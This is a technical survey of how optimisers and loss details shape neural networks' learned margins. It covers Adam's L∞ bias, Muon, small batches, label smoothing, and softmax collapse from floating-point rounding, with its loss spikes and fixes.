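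This makes it puzzling that collapse is so common in deep networks. Width may be part of the explanation. In a very wide model with random starting weights, the logits first move towards a simplex, and by the time they are large, the simplex has become stable. Skip connections may also help. *CÆNL* (2026), which is about a training method that uses collapse as a target, reports a proof that the best solutions of certain ResNets and transformers with weight decay get closer to collapse as depth increases, the opposite of what happens in the plain stack of matrices.

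Garrod and colleagues tested the prediction by adding ReLU layers to the end of a 20-layer ResNet. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding more of these layers reduced the number of effective dimensions in the logits, though the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. Widening the layers generally increased the number on both datasets. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with fewer dimensions tended to do worse on new images, with some exceptions. In such networks, a larger margin relative to the weights can come with worse predictions.

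### Classes of unequal size

The simplex also depends on equal numbers of images per class. If two of four classes have 100 images each and the other two have 10 each, the images of each class still share one point in the max-margin solution of the free-features model, but these points no longer align with the weight vectors.

| Pair of classes | Angle between weight vectors | Angle between features |
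|---|---|---|
| Two large | 117° | 101° |
| One large, one small | 112° | 105° |
| Two small | 85° | 130° |
| Any two, if all were equal in size | 109° | 109° |

Long features add a lot to the penalty in the large classes because 100 images need them, so those classes get long, widely separated weight vectors and short features. For the small classes, moving the features apart adds less to the penalty than moving the weight vectors apart. If the large classes have 1,000 times as many images as the small ones, the angle between the two small classes' weight vectors is only 33 degrees.

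A common remedy is re-weighting, which multiplies the loss on images from small classes by a larger factor. With cross-entropy, this has little effect once margins are large. The loss is then about e^(−m), where m is the margin, so multiplying it by 10 has the same effect as reducing m by log 10, about 2.3. That reduction is large for a margin of around 5 but negligible for one in the hundreds. Re-weighting can therefore still matter if early stopping or weight decay keeps the margins small.

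Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied early training in a small convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on four MNIST digits, using the class sizes in the table above. The network learned to tell the large classes from each other by step 40, large from small by step 150, and the small classes from each other only at step 183. With re-weighting, it made balanced progress on all classes by step 70.

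A free-features model with squared loss can explain the order in which the network learned the distinctions. In this model, the time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the distinction appears in the labels, which depends on the number of images involved. For these class sizes, the predicted times are in the ratio 0.32 to 0.43 to 1. The order is right, but the network learned the second distinction much later than the ratio suggests, possibly because it was trained with a different loss and the Adam algorithm. Re-weighting makes the three predicted times nearly equal. The model ends up with the same logits with or without re-weighting, so the advantage disappears if training continues for long enough.

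### Penalties on the logits

Label smoothing limits the logits of each example instead of the weights, and this changes the direction of the learned weights much more than weight decay does. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* shows that training a linear classifier with such a penalty no longer maximizes its smallest margin. Training instead brings the logits of all the examples as close as possible to a common target, so examples far from the boundary also affect the solution.

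Adding a third positive example at (3, 3) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) shows the difference. The new example is far from the boundary, so the max-margin direction is still (1, 0.5). The squared distance of each margin from a target of 1 approximates a penalised loss near its minimum. Minimising this instead gives weights of (1/7, 2/7), which point along (1, 2). All three examples are still on the correct side, but the normalised margin drops from 0.894 to 0.447. The distant example changes the direction of the weights because the squared loss penalises margins far above the target.

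For Gaussian data, or for any data if the loss is exactly quadratic, the resulting direction is Fisher's linear discriminant. This method divides the difference between the class means by the spread of the data, so it relies more on directions in which the examples of a class vary little. In these cases, the strength of the penalty changes the size of the weights but not their direction. With weight decay, by contrast, the solution approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero.

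With more than two classes, the target for each class has a high logit for that class and equal low logits for all the others. These targets form a simplex in logit space, much as in neural collapse, but the simplex has a fixed, finite size.

A smaller margin does not always make predictions worse. The paper considers data in which one direction separates the two classes perfectly and all the others contain only noise. A penalised classifier learns the right direction if there are more examples than dimensions, whereas an unpenalised one overfits unless there are at least twice as many. Between these two limits, a classifier with a weak penalty first fits all the training examples with a poor direction and learns the right one much later, so nearly all of the improvement on new data comes after training error has reached zero.

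When the useful direction is also noisy, the penalty helps for some combinations of noise and hurts for others. On fixed ResNet-18 features of aeroplanes and cats, adding the penalty raised accuracy, and strengthening it further made little difference. The theory covers only linear classifiers on fixed features, so it doesn't show what label smoothing does when the features are learned along with the classifier.

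## The same data with Adam: a different margin, or none

Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, can change the direction of the weights even if the data and the loss stay the same. Take the earlier pair of examples, (2, 1) with a positive label and (−2, −1) with a negative one. Flipping the sign of the negative example turns the pair into a single positive point at (2, 1). From zero weights, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the example. Sign descent uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and changes every weight by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1).

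Both algorithms are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. Gradient descent measures length with the L2 norm, and sign descent uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. Limiting a step's L∞ norm limits how much each weight can change, so the best step changes every weight by the full amount. Each algorithm finds the direction with the largest margin for its own norm.

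| Weights | Raw margin | Divided by L2 norm | Divided by L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 3 |

The two directions give some new inputs different labels. For example, the point (−2, 3) is negative under (2, 1) and positive under (1, 1). Soudry and colleagues cite a 2018 follow-up in which Gunasekar and others worked out the limiting direction of steepest descent for general norms.

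Adam, a standard algorithm for training large neural networks, resembles sign descent more than gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues multiplied the second coordinate of each of their sixteen points by 20 and trained on the result for two million epochs. Gradient descent approached the L2 max-margin solution, with or without momentum. Adam also reached zero training error, but its weights pointed in a clearly different direction. Stretching the data makes the L2 and L∞ margins easy to tell apart, since for the four original support vectors alone, the L2 margin is now largest along (3, 20) and the L∞ margin along (1, 1). Soudry and colleagues did not determine which margin, if any, Adam was maximising.

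### How Adam scales its steps

For each weight w, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, and the hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. The stability constant ε, usually 10^(−8), prevents division by zero.

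If the gradient changes little over that period, m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to |g|. Their ratio is close to 1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent as long as ε is negligible. With the single point (2, 1), the gradient for the first weight is always twice the gradient for the second. If ε = 0, the factor of 2 cancels in the ratio, and Adam moves exactly along (1, 1).

### When the stability constant takes over

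The gradient shrinks along with the loss. Once √v̂ is far below ε, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly constant, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Wang and colleagues used this in 2021 and 2022 to prove that Adam eventually favours the L2 margin.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) objected that people seldom train until the gradients are as small as ε. They set ε to zero and proved that full-batch Adam on a linear classifier approaches the largest L∞ margin. Their theorem requires β₁ ≤ β₂, a nonzero initial gradient for every weight, and a learning rate that decays to zero but has an infinite sum over all steps. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, their bound on the gap to the maximum shrinks as t^(−1/4), so 16 times as many steps halve it. For gradient descent with a fixed step size, the gap shrinks as 1/log t, so halving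 it requires squaring the number of steps. Adam's bound is also logarithmic if its learning rate falls as 1/t.

Zhang and colleagues generated ten data sets of 50 random points in 50 dimensions and picked the one on which the L2 and L∞ directions differed most. Over a million steps on that data set, Adam approached the largest L∞ margin, both with ε = 0 and with ε = 10^(−8).

The point (2, 1) shows how both theories can be right. Suppose Adam has no memory (β₁ = β₂ = 0), ε is 10^(−8), the loss is exponential and the steps are tiny. When the loss reaches 10^(−8), the weights are about (6.2, 6.1), still almost exactly along (1, 1). From then on they move roughly along (2, 1), but they are already so far from the origin that their overall direction changes slowly. When the loss reaches 10^(−16), they are at (13.5, 9.9), only partly turned towards the L2 solution. With a learning rate of 0.001,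 reaching a loss of 10^(−8) takes about 6,400 steps, and going from there to 10^(−16) takes about 20 billion more.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, proved that this separation is general for full-batch Adam with a small ε and a learning rate of t^(−a), for a between 1/3 and 1. Adam's steps begin to resemble gradient steps after a time proportional to (log(1/ε))^(1/(1 − a)). With a = 1/2, reducing ε from 10^(−4) to 10^(−8) only quadruples this time. At that point, the classifier still has nearly the largest L∞ margin. If the L2 and L∞ solutions differ, the number of steps needed to get within a fixed, small enough distance of the largest L2 margin grows as a power of 1/ε. With a learning rate of 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

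Their experiments used eight synthetic data sets, each with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. At ε = 10^(−11), when Adam's steps were within about 6% of gradient steps, the gap between the L2 margin and its maximum was still 83% as large as the gap for the best L∞ solution. The turn towards the L2 solution comes long after the last training error has gone, and it can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the data.

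### The learning rate and the number of layers

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the L∞ result to deep networks, but only for learning rates that decay quickly. The November follow-up, *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), also covers constant and slowly decaying learning rates. For a learning rate proportional to t^α and a homogeneous network of degree L (the number of layers in a ReLU or linear network without biases), there are three regimes.

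| Regime | With three layers | Margin that Adam favours | Loss after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: α < 1/L − 1 | α < −0.67 | L∞ | log(1/loss) grows as t^(L(α+1)) |
| Intermediate: 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | L∞, under a strong condition | roughly β₂^(t/2) |
| Fast: α > 1/L − 1/2 | α > −0.17 | A weighted L2 margin that depends on the run | roughly β₂^(t/2) |

"Favours" here means that the weights approach the direction of a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin. The theorems cover two classes, full-batch training, infinitely small steps, β₁ ≤ β₂ and ε = 0. They also assume that α > −1, that the loss goes to zero, and that the normalised margin stays above a positive constant.

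The slow regime also requires the direction of the weights to converge and the output to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. In the intermediate regime, the direction of the gradient must converge to one with no zero components, and all the weights then end up equally large in absolute value. It is an open question whether Adam favours the L∞ margin in this regime without that condition. The fast regime needs none of these conditions, and its result covers ReLU networks.

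A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it is in the fast regime for any network with more than two layers. With two layers it is at the upper edge of the intermediate regime, and for a linear classifier at the lower edge. (At the lower edge the loss also falls exponentially, but the theorem does not give the rate.)

The exponential rate comes from v, Adam's running average of past squared gradients. It can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step, so √v can shrink by at most √β₂. If the gradient kept shrinking faster than that, Adam's steps would shrink exponentially and the weights would stop growing. If it shrank more slowly, Adam would move about as fast as sign descent, and the margins would grow so quickly that the gradient would have to shrink faster. These effects balance when the loss is multiplied by about √β₂ at each step, whatever the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls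 tenfold about every 4,600 steps. For gradient descent on a linear classifier, where the loss falls as 1/t, each further tenfold reduction takes nine times as long as all the training before it.

### Why a constant learning rate gives no single margin

In this balance the logit margins grow in proportion to t, so the weights grow as t^(1/L). In a three-layer network the weights' speed therefore falls as t^(−2/3). Because the learning rate is constant, the ratio m̂/√v̂ must shrink at the same rate, and each new squared gradient then adds only a share of order t^(−4/3) to v. The sum of these shares over all future steps is finite, so early gradients never lose all their influence on v. With two layers, the share is of order 1/t, whose sum is infinite, so the influence of early gradients eventually vanishes.

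In the fast regime, v for weight j therefore approaches ωⱼβ₂^t, where ωⱼ is a constant that depends on the whole run. Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum in which each weight has its own fixed multiplier, 1/√ωⱼ. Gronich and Vardi prove that any direction the weights approach is a KKT point of the following problem: minimise

Σ √ωⱼ θⱼ²

while keeping every example's margin at 1 or more. In this sum, θⱼ is the j-th weight. A weight with large early gradients has a large ωⱼ, so making it large costs more.

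Gronich and Vardi illustrate the dependence on the run with a two-layer network with one hidden unit, which computes b(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂). The training points are (2, 1) and (35, 0), both positive. Early in training, the second point can produce large gradients for u₁, which leave ω₁ large. Later, that point is so far from the boundary that only (2, 1) matters, and the weights (u₁, u₂) then point along (2/√ω₁, 1/√ω₂). This direction is (1, 1) if √ω₁ is twice √ω₂, and (1, 3) if √ω₁ is six times √ω₂. They trained the network from 142 starting points for 600,000 steps each. The learning rate was proportional to t^0.15, because a two-layer network is in the fast regime only if the learning rate grows. The runs ended in a wide range of directions, and each run's direction had been nearly constant for the last 100,000 steps.

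Their proof that no fixed margin can explain such results starts with deep linear networks that have one unit per layer. Suppose Adam always favoured small values of some function R of the weights, such as a squared norm. For suitable data, Adam can reach any point on a surface where one example has a margin of exactly 1 and the others have more, depending on its starting weights. At each point, the KKT conditions require the gradient of R to be perpendicular to the surface, so R cannot change along it. By varying the data, Gronich and Vardi connect such surfaces and show that R has the same value everywhere, so it cannot explain why Adam reaches one solution rather than another.

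For wider linear networks with at least two inputs, they prove this only for convex functions R, which include every squared norm. A more complicated R remains possible there. Both proofs use the exponential loss, and neither covers ReLU networks.

### Margins measured on MNIST

Gronich and Vardi tested the three regimes on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST images as even or odd digits. They set ε to zero and, for each of five learning-rate schedules, trained from five sets of very small initial weights until the loss reached 10^(−20). For α between −0.5 and 0, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. At α = −0.7, it fell considerably more slowly.

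The L∞ margin was largest at the end with the slow schedule and smallest with the fast ones, where it was decreasing. The intermediate schedules were less consistent. At α = −0.3, the L∞ margin rose steadily from some starting points, while from others it dipped and then recovered, and in some runs it never regained its peak. This may mean that the predicted growth comes after these runs end, or that the condition on the gradient fails.

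They took ω from the end of one run and used it to compute the weighted margin of all five runs with the same schedule. With a constant learning rate, the run that supplied ω had the largest margin, as the theory predicts, but at α = −0.7 it did not.

They then tried more ordinary settings, with biases, standard starting weights and ε = 10^(−8), for up to a million steps. For most of training, the margins were similar to those with ε = 0. Late in the runs with α of −0.5 or below, the L∞ margin fell and the L2 margin rose, but the ranking of the schedules by L∞ margin stayed the same. These experiments measured margins on the training images, so they do not show which schedule leads to the best predictions on new images.

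### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices, used to train language models. It averages past gradients into a matrix, decomposes this as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and steps along UVᵀ. This sets each nonzero singular value to 1, much as sign descent sets each component of a gradient to 1 or −1. For example, the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) has singular values 2 and 1. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only one nonzero singular value, while Muon replaces the matrix with the identity.

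Muon is steepest descent for the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. In a February paper, Gronich and Vardi proved that in smooth homogeneous networks, Muon favours a margin normalised by a power of the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. Engineers often use Adam alongside Muon for the parameters that are not matrices, and this combination favours a margin based on a mixture of the spectral and L∞ norms. These results assume a quickly decaying learning rate, weights that converge in direction, and an exact matrix decomposition, which Muon only approximates in practice.

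They compared optimisers on two-layer networks trained to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, with a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Normalised gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum the largest L∞ margins. Signum, which applies sign descent to an average of past gradients, reached a larger L∞ margin than Adam. This fits the explanation that Adam favours a large L∞ margin because it resembles sign descent. The pattern was the same with ordinary ReLU activations, which the theorem does not cover.

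### Small batches

The theorems on Adam described so far assume that every step uses the whole training set, but in practice each step usually uses a small batch. Using small batches can change the margin that Adam favours on a linear classifier, although it does not change the one that gradient descent favours. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the extreme case of one example per step.

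Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.9 for the same weight. Their average is 0.05. Full-batch Adam divides 0.05 by itself and takes a full step. If Adam instead processes one example at a time and averages over many steps, m is still about 0.05, but v averages the squares 1 and 0.81, so √v is about 0.95 and the step is only about a twentieth as large. A weight whose gradients nearly cancel across examples therefore moves little, as it would under gradient descent.

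Baek and colleagues proved that this can remove the L∞ bias completely. In their construction, all the features of an example have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Dividing by √v then rescales every weight's gradient equally, and Adam approaches the L2 max-margin solution. They assume that the loss goes to zero, Adam goes through the examples in a fixed order, and the learning rate is t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1. On other data, Adam's margin depends on the examples. Signum, by contrast, keeps its L∞ bias at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

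Without momentum, sign descent on small batches may never classify the whole training set correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example equivalent to two positive points such as (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1). With one point per step, every update is a multiple of (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no point on that line classifies both examples correctly. A full-batch step from zero moves along (1, 1), which classifies both correctly.

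Momentum helps because it averages gradients over batches before the optimiser takes the sign. Li and colleagues proved that, on a linear classifier, steepest descent with momentum, including Signum and Muon, comes close to the largest margin for its own norm, and that the remaining gap vanishes as β₁ approaches 1. Their guarantee is conservative. With ten batches per epoch, it requires β₁ above 0.9989 even for the most favourable data, but a smaller value was enough in an experiment with 200 synthetic examples in batches of 20. In that experiment, normalised gradient descent failed to reach the L2 max-margin solution without momentum, came closer with β₁ = 0.5 and reached it with β₁ = 0.99.

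They also proved that variance reduction recovers the full-batch margin at any batch size, with or without momentum. This method corrects each batch's gradient using the full gradient from the start of the epoch, but its guaranteed convergence is slower. The theorems cover only linear classifiers, but tests on a two-layer network with 1,000 MNIST images agreed with them qualitatively.

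## When the computer rounds the loss to zero

In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy is positive at every finite set of weights, and the theorems on growing margins depend on this. But a computer stores numbers with limited digits, so late in training it can round the loss on a correctly classified example to exactly zero, along with the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse and found that it can stop a network from learning before its accuracy on new data has improved.

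### Adding a tiny number to 1

Take three classes with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. To avoid overflow, standard code first subtracts the largest logit from all three, which gives 0, −18 and −18. It then adds up their exponentials:

1 + 0.000000015 + 0.000000015

The loss, which is the logarithm of this sum, is about 0.00000003. In the common 32-bit format, which has 24 significant binary digits, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 0.00000012. If code adds less than half of that gap to 1, the result rounds back to 1, which is called an absorption error. The computed sum is therefore 1, and the computed loss is log 1 = 0.

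The true gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.00000003, 0.000000015, 0.000000015), and its entries add up to zero. Standard code calculates the first entry as the probability of the correct class minus 1. Because that probability has been rounded to 1, the entry becomes 0. The other two entries stay nonzero because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1. Training therefore still lowers the wrong logits but no longer raises the correct one.

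Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure the margin against all the wrong classes together:

m = correct logit − log Σ e^(wrong logit)

With this definition, the loss is exactly log(1 + e^(−m)) for any number of classes. In the example, m is 18 − log 2, or about 17.3. With ten classes and nine equal wrong logits, m is smaller than the ordinary logit margin by log 9, or about 2.2.

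The loss rounds to zero once e^(−m) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives that, for a format with b significant binary digits, this happens when m exceeds b ln 2. The threshold is about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models that has 8 significant binary digits, 16.6 in 32-bit precision, and 36.7 in 64-bit precision.

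### Millions of steps, or a few thousand

Soudry and colleagues' work on linear classifiers gives an estimate of how many steps gradient descent takes to reach these thresholds. If the support vectors span the data, the margin of each one after t steps is about log(ηt/α), where η is the step size and α is that example's coefficient in the max-margin solution. If η equals α, the margin passes b ln 2 after 2^b steps, which is 256 steps in bf16, about 17 million in 32-bit precision and about 9 × 10^15 in 64-bit precision. The formula describes late training, so the bf16 figure is only rough. Averaging the loss over n examples instead of summing it multiplies all three step counts by n.

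Adam gets there much sooner because its steps do not shrink along with the gradient. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with ε set to zero, the loss eventually falls exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, so the margin grows roughly in proportion to that sum. For the single training point (2, 1), Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 adds 0.003 to the margin at each step, so the margin passes 16.6 after about 5,500 steps. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about 3.4 million steps under the exponential loss.

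Plain gradient descent can also stall for a different reason. Prieto and colleagues found that many of its late updates were too small to change the weights, because adding a tiny number to a weight causes the same kind of absorption error. But softmax collapse is not limited to Adam. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) also reports it with plain stochastic gradient descent, in a run of 20 million steps on 1,000 MNIST images.

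### Learning that stops too early

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. For example, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 97, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 97. They trained it on 40% of all possible pairs, using full-batch gradient descent with slight weight decay. The network got every training example right within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% only after about ten times as many steps.

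Without weight decay, networks trained on small sets of this kind often never grok. To find out why, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to add modulo 113, using 40%, 60% or 70% of the 12,769 possible pairs and no weight decay. At every epoch, they counted the training examples whose loss the computer had rounded to zero. With enough training data, test accuracy rose until this rounding set in, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit precision. With 40% of the pairs, the rounding set in before test accuracy had risen at all, and 64-bit precision did not delay it enough to help.

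The timing shows only a correlation, so the researchers also caused the error on purpose. They removed the correct class's gradient from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network whose test accuracy was rising, and the improvement stopped. Collapse also ended learning when they replaced AdamW with gradient descent that divided each step by the size of the gradient, so the effect does not depend on Adam.

They saw something similar when they trained a network on 200 MNIST images after multiplying its initial weights by 100. Without weight decay, the loss on every training image eventually rounded to zero, and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the loss on some images became positive again, and test accuracy rose further.

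Models trained on modular addition reach such large margins partly because the task is easy to memorise. Each number is normally represented as a list of 113 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, training and test accuracy rose together.

### Mostly scaling, with a little turning

After their networks had fitted the training data, Prieto and colleagues compared each update with the direction of the current weights. The two soon became closely aligned, especially in the later layers, where the cosine of the angle between them reached 0.9. At that value, 81% of the update's squared length scales up the weights. Scaling up the last layer lowers the loss and brings collapse closer without changing any predictions.

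This is compatible with Lyu and Li's theorem that the smoothed normalised margin never falls once the loss is low enough. In the earlier example with training points (1, 0) and (0, 2), the update at t = 1,000 is only 4.4 degrees away from the weights (a cosine of 0.997). The small component of such updates perpendicular to the weights still keeps the normalised margin growing and, by t = 1,000,000, changes the predicted class of the point (−4, 7).

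The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, though, and Lyu and Li took care to avoid rounding errors in their experiments. They summed the exponentials of the wrong classes separately, then used log1p, a standard function that calculates log(1 + x) accurately even when x is tiny.

At epoch 38 of the main MNIST run, the average loss was about 10^(−10), so at least 99.8% of the training images must have had losses that standard 32-bit code would have rounded to zero. The normalised margin grew about twentyfold after that point, but with standard code it might have stopped growing much earlier.

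### Two remedies

Prieto and colleagues' first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this function gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability of the correct class is then 0.98 and the loss is 0.02, which is far too large to round to zero. With StableMax, the network trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay even though its weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

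StableMax also changes the problem training solves. Its loss falls only as a power of the logits, and Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a linear classifier with such a loss does not converge to the max-margin solution.

The second remedy, ⊥Grad, keeps softmax but removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights. If g is the gradient and θ the weights, the update uses

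g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ.

A small enough step in the remaining direction still lowers the loss, unless that remainder is zero. A small transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay after memorisation. Prieto and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps for a similar reason, because it shrinks the weights and so counteracts the scaling.

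They also tried both methods on ordinary tasks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer ResNet on images and for GPT-2 Small on text. For text, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top five.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 87.2 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| StableMax | 87.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 51.9 |
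| ⊥Grad | 87.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 59.6 |

CIFAR-100 was the only dataset where ⊥Grad clearly helped, and StableMax was much worse on the two largest datasets. The baseline runs used weight decay and lasted at most 100 epochs, so collapse may not have been limiting them.

### A corrected formula

Barron and colleagues keep ordinary cross-entropy and change only how the computer calculates it. They leave the correct class out of the sum of exponentials, find m from the other classes, and calculate the loss as log(1 + e^(−m)) with log1p. This function of −m is called softplus. Standard code obtains the gradient for the correct logit from the first of two expressions, and the corrected code from the second:

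1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but the first subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses the small difference between them. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the corrected code returns the right loss, about 0.00000003, and gradients that add up to zero. It stays accurate in 32-bit precision up to a margin of about 88, where e^(−m) becomes too small for the format.

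Maaz tested the first published version of the code on randomly generated logits and found that it returned undefined gradients if one logit was extremely far above all the others. Gaps that large also occur in language models, whose attention layers hide some positions by setting their scores to minus infinity. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the code. They believe an AI agent introduced the error while simplifying the code for publication, and report that the version they used for their results did not contain it.

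### Sudden spikes in the loss

When people train networks with Adam for a very long time, the loss sometimes stays near zero for thousands of steps and then suddenly shoots up. Thilak and others described these spikes in 2022 and called them slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced them to softmax collapse. Calculating only the loss in 64-bit precision, with everything else still in 32-bit, was enough to remove the spikes. They explain a spike in four steps:

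1. After collapse, the gradients of the last layer no longer add up to zero across the classes. The weight vectors of all the classes therefore drift together, away from the average feature vector.
2. This drift pushes the features in the opposite direction, which strengthens the drift. Both averages start to grow exponentially, and examples near a boundary move faster than the rest, so some of their margins shrink.
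3. A few examples fall back below the rounding threshold, and the gradient of their correct class suddenly reappears.
4. Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny by then. Adam divides the new gradient by its square root and takes a step about 50 times as large as the previous one, which sends the loss up to the level of random guessing.

With weight decay, Barron and colleagues add, the shrinking weights can also pull examples back below the threshold.

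Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average from each example's logit gradients, so that they summed to zero again, and the spikes disappeared. They also tried switching from Adam to plain gradient descent, with a step size of 100,000, as soon as the loss reached zero. A spike still occurred at about the same epoch, but the network never recovered. Adam therefore matters mainly because it allows very large steps and can adjust afterwards.

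With full-batch training on CIFAR-10, spikes appeared in all 20 runs with four types of network, but not in an 18-layer ResNet. There the probabilities of the wrong classes kept falling so quickly that the drift never became exponential. Van den Beemt and colleagues likewise found that the loss on 1,000 MNIST images became unstable in 32-bit precision when many examples had collapsed, and stayed stable in 64-bit precision. (They also found that rounding errors can make a network look harder to fool than it really is.)

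Spikes are rare in ordinary training. Weight decay limits the margins, and with small batches it is unlikely that all the examples collapse at once. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG network in batches of 256 for a million steps. About half of the images had a loss of exactly zero by the end, but gradients from the rest kept Adam's averages from shrinking too far.

Collapse also affected a language model with 110 million parameters. In each step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in highly predictable phrases such as "example.org". Calculating the loss in 64-bit precision did not slow the growth of this model's logits. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 in 64-bit precision and 183 in 32-bit precision, so rounding cannot be the main cause of the growth in this model. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to the very unequal frequencies of words. Barron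 and colleagues say that margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in large-scale training.

The evidence on whether spikes help or hurt is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Barron and colleagues saw accuracy fall after a spike on a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay or layer normalisation. Networks using the standard and corrected formulas performed similarly until test accuracy reached 61%. The margin then reached the 32-bit threshold, and a single spike cut accuracy to 23% with the standard formula, while the network using the corrected formula continued to 85%.

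They suggest that spikes can appear to help if a network has layer normalisation before its output and no weight decay. In such a network, scaling up the weights before the normalisation does not change the logits but makes later steps smaller relative to the weights, so a spike acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate.

### Where weight decay balances Adam's ε

With the corrected formula and weight decay, Barron and colleagues found that the margin levelled off at about 18 under Adam's default settings. AdamW changes each weight θ by −η times

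m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and m̂ and v̂ are Adam's averages of the gradient and its square. If training comes to rest, m̂ equals the gradient g and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so

g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ.

While g is much larger than ε in size, the left side is close to 1 or −1, however small the loss has become. Once g is much smaller than ε, the left side is about g/ε and shrinks as the margin grows. The two sides then balance when |g| is about ελ|θ|. The gradient is proportional to e^(−m), so the margin stops growing at

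m ≈ log(1/ε).

This rule leaves out λ and the size of the weights, which affect the result only through their logarithms. Their effect is visible in the earlier example of a single weight w, with a loss of e^(−w) and a weight decay of 0.0005. AdamW with ε = 10^(−8) stops at w = 22.9, somewhat above log(1/ε), which is 18.4, and far beyond the 5.84 that plain gradient descent reached. An ordinary penalty of strength ελ, or 5 × 10^(−12), would also stop the weight at 22.9. So when the gradients are far below ε, AdamW stops at nearly the same point as a very weak ordinary penalty would produce.

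The rule also explains why spikes occur with the default ε of 10^(−8). The predicted margin is 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so in standard code the margin reaches the threshold before training can settle. With ε = 10^(−7), the predicted margin is 16.1, and training settles without spikes.

Barron and colleagues tested the rule on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 31 from half of all pairs, with λ = 1. Each cell gives the average test accuracy over three to five runs, followed by the final margin in brackets.

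| Loss calculation | ε = 10^(−8) | ε = 10^(−12) | ε = 10^(−16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin | 18.4 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% (5.1) | 94.9% (5.6) | 94.2% (5.8) |
| Standard, 32-bit | 94.3% (13.0) | 96.4% (15.1) | 96.5% (12.7) |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% (17.9) | 100.0% (27.4) | 97.2% (30.1) |
| Corrected, 32-bit | 100.0% (17.9) | 99.6% (27.4) | 99.0% (36.8) |
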